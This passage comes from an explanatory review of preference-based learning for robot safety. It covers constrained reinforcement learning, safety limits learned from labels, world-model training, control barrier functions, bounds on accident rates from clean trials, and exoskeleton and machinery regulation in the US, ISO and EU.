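All the exoskeleton wearers in the table were able-bodied volunteers. According to the paper on the six-person trial, people with paraplegia will probably have different preferences. The sessions were also short. Twelve comparisons took about nine minutes of walking in the trial by Ramella and colleagues, and the six-person trial included about an hour in the exoskeleton. All five trials checked the learned preferences soon after training, so they couldn't show whether a gait that felt good for 20 seconds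 would still feel good after a day's walking.

Torne and colleagues measured how often the arm succeeded at the task, which is a poor guide to safety. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn that a robot can complete a task while behaving dangerously, and they find little direct evidence about the safety of learned policies. The exoskeleton trials didn't rely on preferences for safety, because the researchers used wearers' answers only to choose among permitted settings. Atalante's gaits came from a library that engineers had computed to be stable. Ramella and colleagues capped the strength of the assistance at a level they expected to be comfortable, and Liu and colleagues kept every setting within a range they had fixed beforehand.

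## Experiments on learning safety limits from preferences

Limits set by engineers were enough for the exoskeleton trials, but a kitchen robot has too many possible movements for anyone to list the safe ones. Some researchers have therefore tried to teach safety through preferences as well. However, a preference for safer behaviour makes unsafe behaviour less likely without excluding it, because a large enough gain in speed can outweigh the low score a reward model gives a dangerous movement.

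### Costs, budgets and violations

The usual alternative is to count danger separately from reward. A cost function gives each state and action a number for how unsafe it is, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The budget, $d$, is the highest total cost the robot may incur in an attempt, on average. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le d,$$

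where $J^R(\pi)$ is the policy's average total reward and $J^C(\pi)$ its average total cost. A policy that exceeds the budget violates the constraint. Researchers also call a single unsafe step a violation.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a trip by a fast route and 9 by a slow one. On the fast route, it hits someone once in 1,000 trips. If a collision loses the robot 500 points, the fast route averages 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points, so a robot that maximises the weighted sum will take it despite the collisions. A penalty above 1,000 would make it choose the slow route, but if the saved time became worth more and the fast route earned 12 points, the penalty would have to exceed 3,000.

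With a budget of zero collisions, the robot can't take the fast route, however much time it saves. It could take that route on one trip in ten if the budget were one collision in 10,000 trips.

A common training method penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it while the average cost is over the budget and lowering it while the average is under. Nobody has to guess the right penalty, but the robot may exceed the budget until the penalty settles. Someone also still has to supply the cost function and the budget.

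### Learning the cost function from labels

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, estimate the cost function and the limit from labels. For each pair of trajectories, the labels record which one was safer and whether each was safe or unsafe. The safe and unsafe labels are necessary because comparisons alone don't fix a limit. The software treats "safe" as a win over an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose cost it sets to 0. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the estimated cost of trajectory $\tau$, then

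$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat C(\tau)}},$$

and the robot has to keep its average estimated cost at or below 0.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model can get every label right and still misjudge this average, because the labels don't show how much worse an unsafe attempt is. Suppose the true budget is 20. Nine attempts have a cost of 10 each, and the tenth has a cost of 150 because one collision leads to several more. The true average is 24, which is over the budget. If the cost model gives each safe attempt −0.2 and the unsafe one 1, it classifies all ten correctly, but its average is −0.08, so the policy appears to be within the limit.

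The remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. For an unsafe trajectory, the loss uses $\hat C(\tau) - \delta$ in place of $\hat C(\tau)$, which pushes the trajectory's estimated cost higher. If this raised the tenth attempt's estimated cost from 1 to 2, the average would be 0.02, just over the limit. During policy training, the software adjusts $\delta$ so that the share of trajectories the model classes as unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe.

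They tested this on six simulated tasks. Three involved running under a speed limit, and three involved reaching a target, pushing a box or pressing a button without hitting obstacles. A simulated teacher answered 20,000 queries for each method that learned from labels. One of these methods used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Another, RLSF, learns to class individual steps as safe or unsafe. The table gives the average true cost per attempt:

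| Task | Budget | True costs given | Dead zone | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Reaching a target | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Pushing a box | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Pressing a button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

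The dead-zone method stayed within the budget on average in all six tasks, while the ordinary model exceeded it in five. RLSF stayed well within the budget but was so cautious that it earned little reward. When the task was to reach a target, it earned 5.8, compared with 23.4 for the dead-zone method and 23.5 for the robot given the true costs. The dead-zone method also lost some reward, most clearly when pushing a box, where it earned a third less than the robot given the true costs.

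On the button task, the ordinary cost model was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone model (82% compared with 80%), but the robot trained with it exceeded the budget by more than a quarter. As with learned rewards, accuracy on labels poorly predicts how the robot will behave.

Results also varied between training runs. For the dead-zone method on the button task, the standard deviation across five runs was 5.7, so some runs probably exceeded the budget of 40. The budgets are also generous. A budget of 20 in the target task allows about 20 collisions in an attempt of 1,000 steps. When the researchers lowered the budget to 20 for the button task, the reward fell from 9.0 to 2.6 even for the robot with the true costs. Although these experiments test whether software can find a limit, they don't test whether a robot that respects it is safe enough to work near people.

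Li, Ruan and Geng prove that the dead zone raises the estimated costs of unsafe trajectories, and that training converges to a locally optimal policy under the learned constraint. The second proof relies on assumptions about how smoothly and how fast the parts of the system learn. Neither result shows that the learned constraint matches the true one. For example, too large a dead zone makes the robot overcautious. The method also assumes that labels contain no mistakes. In addition, 18,000 of the 20,000 queries used trajectories from a robot trained on the true costs, and a real project wouldn't have such a robot.

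### Dangers that everyone wants to avoid

People who want different things from a robot may still object to the same dangers. For example, one user may want a delivery robot to hurry and another may want it to go slowly, but neither wants it to hit anyone. Lin and Brown try to infer these shared safety limits from ordinary comparisons, without asking anyone what is safe, and then apply them to new tasks.

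They assume that everyone subtracts the same penalty, $K$, for each unsafe step. If $K$ is more than twice the largest total that anyone's own goals could add or subtract over a trajectory, everyone will prefer every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. They prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons will then score every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. For a new task, though, someone would have to add this learned reward to the task's own reward and choose a weight for each. The robot will ignore danger if the learned reward has too little weight, and will pursue the crowd's goals instead of the new one if it has too much.

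Their method combines skills instead of rewards. A neural network takes in 16 of one person's comparisons and summarises what that person seems to want in four numbers. The software then trains a policy that takes these numbers as input, so each setting produces behaviour that someone with the corresponding goals would like. For a new task, a second policy, trained mainly on that task's reward, chooses the four numbers at each step but can't choose movements directly. If every setting avoids danger, the robot should too, whatever the new reward encourages.

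If every skill is the best possible for its learned reward, the combined behaviour is provably safe. For imperfect skills, the expected number of violations in an attempt is at most

$$\frac{m\,\delta_{\max}}{K},$$

where $m$ is the number of times the robot calls on a skill and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest amount by which any skill falls short of the best total reward. With $K = 10$, a shortfall of 2 and ten skills in a row, the limit is two violations. But the second policy can switch skills at every step, and over 200 steps the same shortfall would allow 40.

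Both results assume unlimited labels, no mistakes and that people really agree about what is dangerous. They also assume that a safe way to continue always exists, but a robot that switches skills while moving quickly towards a wall may not be able to stop in time. The experiments used a penalty of 10 because larger ones interfered with exploration. In one running task, however, people's own goals could earn up to 1 point per step over clips of 64 steps, so the proof would require a penalty above 128.

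The measured results were nevertheless good. In that running task, which had fixed walls, a robot trained only on the task reward averaged 67.4 violations per attempt, and the combined skills reduced this to zero. A four-legged robot with a speed limit went from 488.1 violations to 0.6 or 3.5, depending on the version of the method. The weakest result was on a task with randomly placed hazards, where violations fell from 2.2 to 0.4 or 0.2. Across six tasks, the robots earned about 92% of the reward earned by a method given the true safety penalty. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weights earned 82% and led to more violations.

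All the labels came from simulated users. When Lin and Brown reversed some of them at random, safety violations increased but the task reward hardly changed. Someone who checked only the task reward would therefore not notice that the reversed labels had made the robot less safe.

### Unsafe behaviour before the reward model is any good

A reward model needs examples of danger to learn what to avoid. Lin and Brown got these examples from simulated robots that spent half of their training with no safety penalty. Early training is especially risky on a physical robot, because the policy is close to random and the reward model has too few labels to discourage dangerous behavior. PEBBLE's search for unfamiliar states could add to the risk.

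In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on a hand-written reward in a simulated car-racing game, spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance. Training a real car this way would be too dangerous if the grass were a pavement.

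One solution is to let the mistakes happen in a world model, a dynamics model that learns from recordings and predicts images. ReQueST, an earlier method, searches a world model for the clips whose labels would be most informative. A person labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe, the software updates the reward model, and the search repeats. Nobody has to watch a real robot do anything dangerous, but the search is slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate. One of its best results needed 75 clips, which took about four hours to generate.

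In the researchers' own method, DROPJ, a person produces the clips by driving the car inside the world model with the arrow keys, deliberately making some mistakes. Ten drives took five minutes. The person then views pairs of 20-step clips and judges whether each clip is safe. The researchers call this judgment a justification. If only one clip is safe, the software automatically records it as preferred. If both are safe, the person chooses the better one, and if neither is, the software records a tie.

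A choice based on safety gets a label of 1, while a choice between two safe clips gets 0.75. The usual loss is lowest when the Bradley-Terry probability equals the label. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in total reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, whereas no finite difference gives a probability of 1. Training therefore moves the gap between a good safe clip and a worse one towards about 1.1, but keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips. The paper includes a proof that safety labels affect the reward model more strongly. The labels don't guarantee safe behaviour, because unsafe clips still have a finite reward.

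In the real game, the software uses the world model to plan a few actions at a time. After 500 questions, which took about 66 minutes, the car left the road significantly less often than cars trained on plain comparisons (p = 0.0036) or on comparisons with an "equal" option (p = 0.0215). It slowed for bends, and its driving score was lower than with the "equal" option (p = 0.0058). Plain comparisons had no obvious effect on how often the car left the road, compared with labelling single moments. The improvement in safety in this experiment came from asking about safety directly.

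In a harder version with potholes and other cars, each danger had its own label value. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the value for potholes from 1 to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the value for grass instead had the opposite effect. A reward model that covers several dangers trades one against another, the same problem as with the delivery robot's weighted sum.

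DROPJ and ReQueST caused no unsafe steps during training, because it all took place in the world model. But the world model needs recordings that include failures. The researchers recorded 600 drives in the original game, sometimes driving dangerously on purpose. For physical robots, they suggest staging harmless failures, such as dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

A world model may also be wrong about situations missing from its recordings. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of both the road and the grass, the car drove much worse. The robot can therefore still violate safety limits once it is in use. The researchers tested each trained car on only ten drives, all in the game, and name a physical robot as a next step.

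### Recognising danger in a short clip

These methods depend on people noticing danger when they see it. To check this, Kazantzidis and colleagues had two people label the same 600 pairs of clips. Both people skipped 172 of the pairs. They answered the rest as follows:

| | At least one unsafe clip | Both clips safe |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 287 | 75 |
| Different answers | 6 | 22 |
| One person skipped | 32 | 6 |

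When both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that involved danger and 23% of those that didn't. People may agree more readily about what is dangerous than about what is better. However, this test was easy because the camera looked down on the track, the grass was a different colour from the road, and both people knew the rule. Some of the clips they skipped were flawed predictions by the world model, but others were borderline cases, which matter most for deciding where a limit lies. The second person treated most driving near the edge as safe, and the car trained on those labels drove close to the grass slightly more often, though it never left the road in the tests.

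A clip can also end before any harm occurs. In the version with obstacles, people preferred other clips to ones where the car was heading for an obstacle but hadn't hit it yet. Such clips count as safe, so the danger affected only the ordinary preferences, and the researchers therefore gave these full weight in that version. A comparison can reveal a danger that a question about what happened in the clip would miss, if the person imagines what comes next, as Knox and colleagues argue people do.

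Mistakes about danger did far more damage than other mistakes. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers about pairs with no unsafe clip, the car still rarely left the road. For pairs with an unsafe clip, the method was somewhat resistant when up to 10% of the answers were wrong, but it broke down above 15%. This leaves little margin if people misjudge danger as often as they mislabelled preferences in earlier experiments. Small contacts, like the one people missed in the study by Lyu and colleagues, may be much harder to see than a car on the grass.

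### Preferences inside enforced limits

A learned reward or cost influences what a policy tends to do, but it doesn't stop the robot from carrying out a dangerous command. A controller can do this by checking each command first. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot near a wall, $h$ could be its distance from the wall minus a margin of 20 centimetres. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

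$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h(x)$ is how fast $h$ changes under the command and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it may not go any further. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot 1 metre from the limit may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second.

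A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies this condition will never cross the limit. The proof assumes that the model of the robot's motion is accurate, that the robot's sensors measure its state correctly, and that some available command always satisfies the condition. If something pushes the robot, a weaker guarantee applies, and the robot may cross the limit, but only by an amount that depends on the strength of the push.

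Engineers can add margins for each kind of error, but a robot with margins for the worst case of every error may hardly move. In practice, engineers often give up part of the guarantee and adjust the margins by judgment. Cosner and colleagues use preferences to adjust them. A person watches the robot walk with different controller settings, compares how well it performed, and labels each setting "safe" or "unsafe". The software avoids settings it predicts the person would call unsafe, using the same rule as the exoskeleton trial in which wearers rated gaits from "very bad" to "good".

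That rule makes the software less likely to try unsafe settings but doesn't rule them out. In a test with an artificial preference function, averaged over 50 runs, the rule reduced the number of unsafe settings tried and barely affected how accurately the software found the best one. Other algorithms are guaranteed never to try a setting below a safety threshold. Cosner and colleagues consider those algorithms too cautious for this purpose. They treat a setting labelled unsafe as undesirable, not catastrophic, because the controller already accounts for safety.

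Theirs is the only method in this section that was tested on a physical robot. They used it to tune a four-legged robot in simulation, in a laboratory and outdoors. *POLAR* (2022), which presents a software toolbox for preference learning, cites this work as a way to find behaviour people prefer "while still preserving safety guarantees". But the tuned settings include the allowances for sensor errors and disturbances. If someone prefers a bolder robot, the software may choose smaller allowances, and the guarantee will then cover only smaller errors and disturbances.

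Someone also has to write $h$. This is practical for "stay 20 centimetres from the wall", but much harder for "don't point knives at the guests", which requires software that can locate both the blade and the people. Household tasks also involve deliberate contact, so a rule against touching things would not work. Kim and colleagues find little formal support for the safety of long manipulation tasks that involve contact. Limits that nobody can write as a formula would have to be learned from labels, and so far the evidence that robots can do this comes from simulations.

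## Deployment: approval, different users and rare events

A robot in a home or clinic has to stay safe through thousands of uses, often near people who had no part in training it. Research on preference-based learning has produced almost no evidence about this. The trials on physical robots were short, and none followed a robot into everyday use and counted what went wrong. Manufacturers may keep such records privately.

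### What a field record would have to show

A useful record would give the number of tasks or hours of use, along with every injury, collision and near miss and every time someone had to stop the robot. It would cover visitors and passers-by as well as owners, and identify the software version. It would also include results from the same robot running a standard policy. Otherwise, a good safety record might be due to a speed limit engineers had set rather than to anything the robot learned from its users.

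In their survey of robot manipulation, Kim and colleagues count alignment as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it to something specific, such as fewer hazards or fewer unsafe states, so user satisfaction alone is not enough. They also point out that a small early mistake in a long task may cause harm only several steps later, so a record has to cover whole tasks, not just short clips.

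### How little 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a robot completes 300 independent trials without an accident. The 95% upper bound on its accident rate is the rate $p$ at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The true rate could therefore still be about 1 in 100. At that rate, a household robot that does 20 tasks a day would have an accident every five days on average. Even a robot with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the 300-trial test 74% of the time, and it would then cause about seven accidents a year.

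For more than a few dozen trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without an accident | 95% upper bound on the accident rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested each simulated car on ten drives, so a car that never left the road in those tests might still leave it on a quarter of all drives. To bound the accident rate below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 trials with no accidents, or about 47,000 with one.

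The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the policy stays the same throughout. Three hundred runs in one kitchen with the same six cups are little evidence of how the robot will behave in a kitchen with a toddler in it.

### What approval asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates powered exoskeletons for people with paralysed or weakened legs as prescription medical devices. Its order *Classification of the Powered Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (2015) put them in Class II, which is for devices that need "special controls" (requirements specific to one type of device) as well as the general rules for medical devices. An FDA database entry still listed them in Class II in July 2026.

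The risks in the order include falls, pressure sores, changes in blood pressure, unintended movements and mistakes by the user. Before selling an exoskeleton, a manufacturer has to notify the FDA and meet the special controls, which include:

- analysing hazards in the software, and verifying and validating it;
- testing the device's commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions;
- running clinical tests that record any harm, with obstacles and terrain like those the wearer will meet;
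- training the clinician, the wearer and the wearer's companion.

None of the controls is about which gait the wearer prefers. Comparisons can help choose a comfortable gait, but the manufacturer still has to show that the device is safe with the gaits its software may select.

Industrial and household robots come under different standards. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of its main standard for industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1: Industrial robots* (2025). The revision added rules on cybersecurity and new classes of robot, each with its own safety requirements and test methods, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. The United States has adapted it as a national standard, as van der Hoeven (2025) reported in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety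 Standard*. The ISO standard does not cover the hazards that arise when the public has access to a robot, as with service robots and consumer products.

A kitchen robot would instead come under ISO 13482. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal-care robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft covers personal and commercial service robots, but not industrial or medical ones, and bases its requirements on the conditions under which a robot and a person touch.

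The European Union's Machinery Regulation (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2023) deals directly with machines that learn, and covers machines for consumers as well as for industry. It will apply from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains that a correction moved the date. A 2026 document from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the later date.

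Under the regulation, a manufacturer must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even "during the machinery or related product learning phase". A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its safety software must record data about its decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year.

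A summary by the European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. They include safety components that learn and machines with such systems built in. The rule covers learning software only if it performs a safety function. Software that learns how to keep a robot arm away from people would therefore need an outside assessment, while software that learns how someone likes the table set would not need one under this rule.

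These rules are still changing. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves most technical requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should in principle need one assessment instead of two. How well this works will depend on the new requirements, which the European Commission has yet to write and which must apply by 2 August 2028.

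### A policy that changes with every label

The Machinery Regulation does not ban learning after a sale, but it requires the risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees and any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. It is hard to know which changes could be hazardous because, in a neural network, a label about one movement adjusts weights that also affect other movements. If someone prefers the robot to clear plates faster, it may also start moving faster behind an occupied chair, even though nobody labelled that movement.

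Strictly, each update produces a new policy, and earlier test results describe the old one. A robot that does 20 tasks a day and updates weekly performs only 140 tasks with each version. Even if all 140 go well, the upper bound on that version's accident rate is about 1 in 47. Results from earlier versions are useful evidence only if the manufacturer can show that the update barely changed the relevant behaviour.

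One solution is to freeze the network and let users adjust only its inputs. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a single policy for simulated household robots that search for objects. The policy receives a weight for each of several aims, such as speed, exploration and safety, so it can adapt to a new user without retraining. The software can estimate a user's weights from demonstrations, comparisons or written instructions, and comparisons worked best.

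The manufacturer still has to validate the whole range of settings. Three weights that add up to 1 and change in steps of 0.1 give 66 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 19,800 trials and bound its accident rate at only about 1 in 100. Neighbouring settings probably produce similar behaviour, which would reduce the work, but someone has to check that.

### PREC: a few policies for many people

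Another solution is to train a small number of policies and assign each user to one of them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, call their version PREC. The manufacturer decides how many groups to have, and the software then works as follows:

1. It trains a network on everyone's recorded trajectories, without using any labels, to predict how each action changes the robot's state. The network learns a compact description of behaviour, which the software then keeps fixed.
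2. Each user labels a different set of short clips as "good" or "bad".
3. The software creates one reward model per group, on top of the fixed network.
4. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels.
5. It retrains each reward model, mainly on the labels of the group's own members.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 eight times, then trains one policy for each group from the recorded trajectories.

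In step 4, the software multiplies the probabilities that each group's reward model gives to a user's labels, then puts the user in the group with the highest product. Suppose a user has labelled three clips. The first group's model gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second group's gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so the user joins the first group.

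In step 5, members' labels have a weight of 1 and everyone else's have a weight of 0.05. If a group has five of 30 users, the other 25 together count as much as 1.25 members. This "leak" stops a tiny group's reward model from overfitting to a handful of labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that repeating steps 4 and 5 never makes the overall fit worse, by a measure that includes the leak, but this does not guarantee that the software finds the right groups.

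PREC was tested with 30 simulated users on four simulated walking and running robots. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability, regular steps and low energy use, and called a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With five groups, PREC had a silhouette score of 0.54, where 1 means compact, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the three qualities. With two groups, the difference was small (0.64 compared with 0.62).

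The policies also generally satisfied users better than one shared policy or 30 personal ones when each user gave 50 or 100 labels. This remained largely true when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. For the four-legged robot, however, the average score across the versions with two, three and five groups was still only 0.468, below what a simulated user would call good. The least satisfied 30% of users averaged 0.165.

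The advantage also depended on having few labels. On Hopper, PREC did much better than personal policies when each user gave 10 to 50 labels, but personal policies had the highest average satisfaction when each gave 500. White and colleagues measured a rate of 14 ratings a minute, so 500 labels would take about 36 minutes, which many owners might accept for a robot they use every day. The stronger argument for groups is therefore that a manufacturer can test three policies more thoroughly than thousands. It could also use new users' labels to choose a policy that has already passed its tests, instead of changing the policy.

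PREC has so far learned only from simulated users, and the researchers leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. It uses good/bad labels, so its results are not evidence about learning from pairwise comparisons. The experiments measured how well policies matched preferences, not how safe they were, so a manufacturer would still have to validate each policy.

### When users disagree

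Suppose three people share a robot and the manufacturer has two policies to choose from. The table gives each person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Fast policy | Moderate policy |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second person | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Third person | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Least satisfied person | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The fast policy scores better on the average, while the moderate one scores better on the other two measures. Kim, Lee and colleagues report all three kinds of measure, and for the second they use the least satisfied 30% of users. Choosing which measure to use is a judgement about fairness that collecting more labels can't settle.

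All three measures also require satisfaction scores to be comparable between people. The simulated users' scores shared a scale by design, but real people's comparisons don't provide one, because someone with strong preferences and someone who answers carefully can give similar labels. Pooling the labels doesn't solve this, since the people who supply the most labels can then decide the result.

The case for personal policies is strongest when the user bears the consequences, as an exoskeleton wearer does. A personal policy also keeps the majority's preferences from overriding those of people with unusual needs.

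Shared policies have the advantage when accidents are rare. If 100 owners each use the same policy for 300 tasks without an accident, the record covers 30,000 tasks and the upper bound on the accident rate is about 1 in 10,000. If each owner has a separate personal policy, the record for each policy covers only 300 tasks. However, one fault in a shared policy can affect every robot at once. A household may also need a shared policy because several people live with the same robot.

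### People who gave no labels

A bystander can bear the risk of a robot's behaviour without having any say in it. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues describe an "Urgent" user who wants an object found quickly, and suggest weights of 1 for speed, 0 for exploration and 0 for safety, which here means avoiding collisions. These weights may suit someone alone in a hurry, but a child playing on the floor would bear part of the risk. Similarly, Basu and colleagues asked passengers how they wanted a car to drive, but didn't ask the pedestrians it might pass.

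Adding the bystander to the average does not solve this. Suppose a faster policy raises the satisfaction of 30 users by 0.1 each and lowers one bystander's from 1 to 0. The total rises by 2, so the faster policy has the higher average. Giving the bystander a larger weight only raises the amount of convenience needed to outweigh the harm.

Safety law protects bystanders whether or not anyone has collected their preferences. The Machinery Regulation requires that an operator can make sure nobody is in a danger zone before starting a machine, or that the machine can't start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people early enough for them to get away or prevent it from starting. An owner's preference for speed therefore can't justify a hazardous setting. Methods that learn safety limits from labels don't offer the same protection if all the labels come from owners.

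Discomfort is harder to regulate than injury. The regulation requires manufacturers to address psychological stress from working alongside a machine, but it doesn't specify how close a robot arm may pass to a dinner guest. Preferences are useful for questions like this, as long as some of the people labeling have sat at the table while the arm moved past them.
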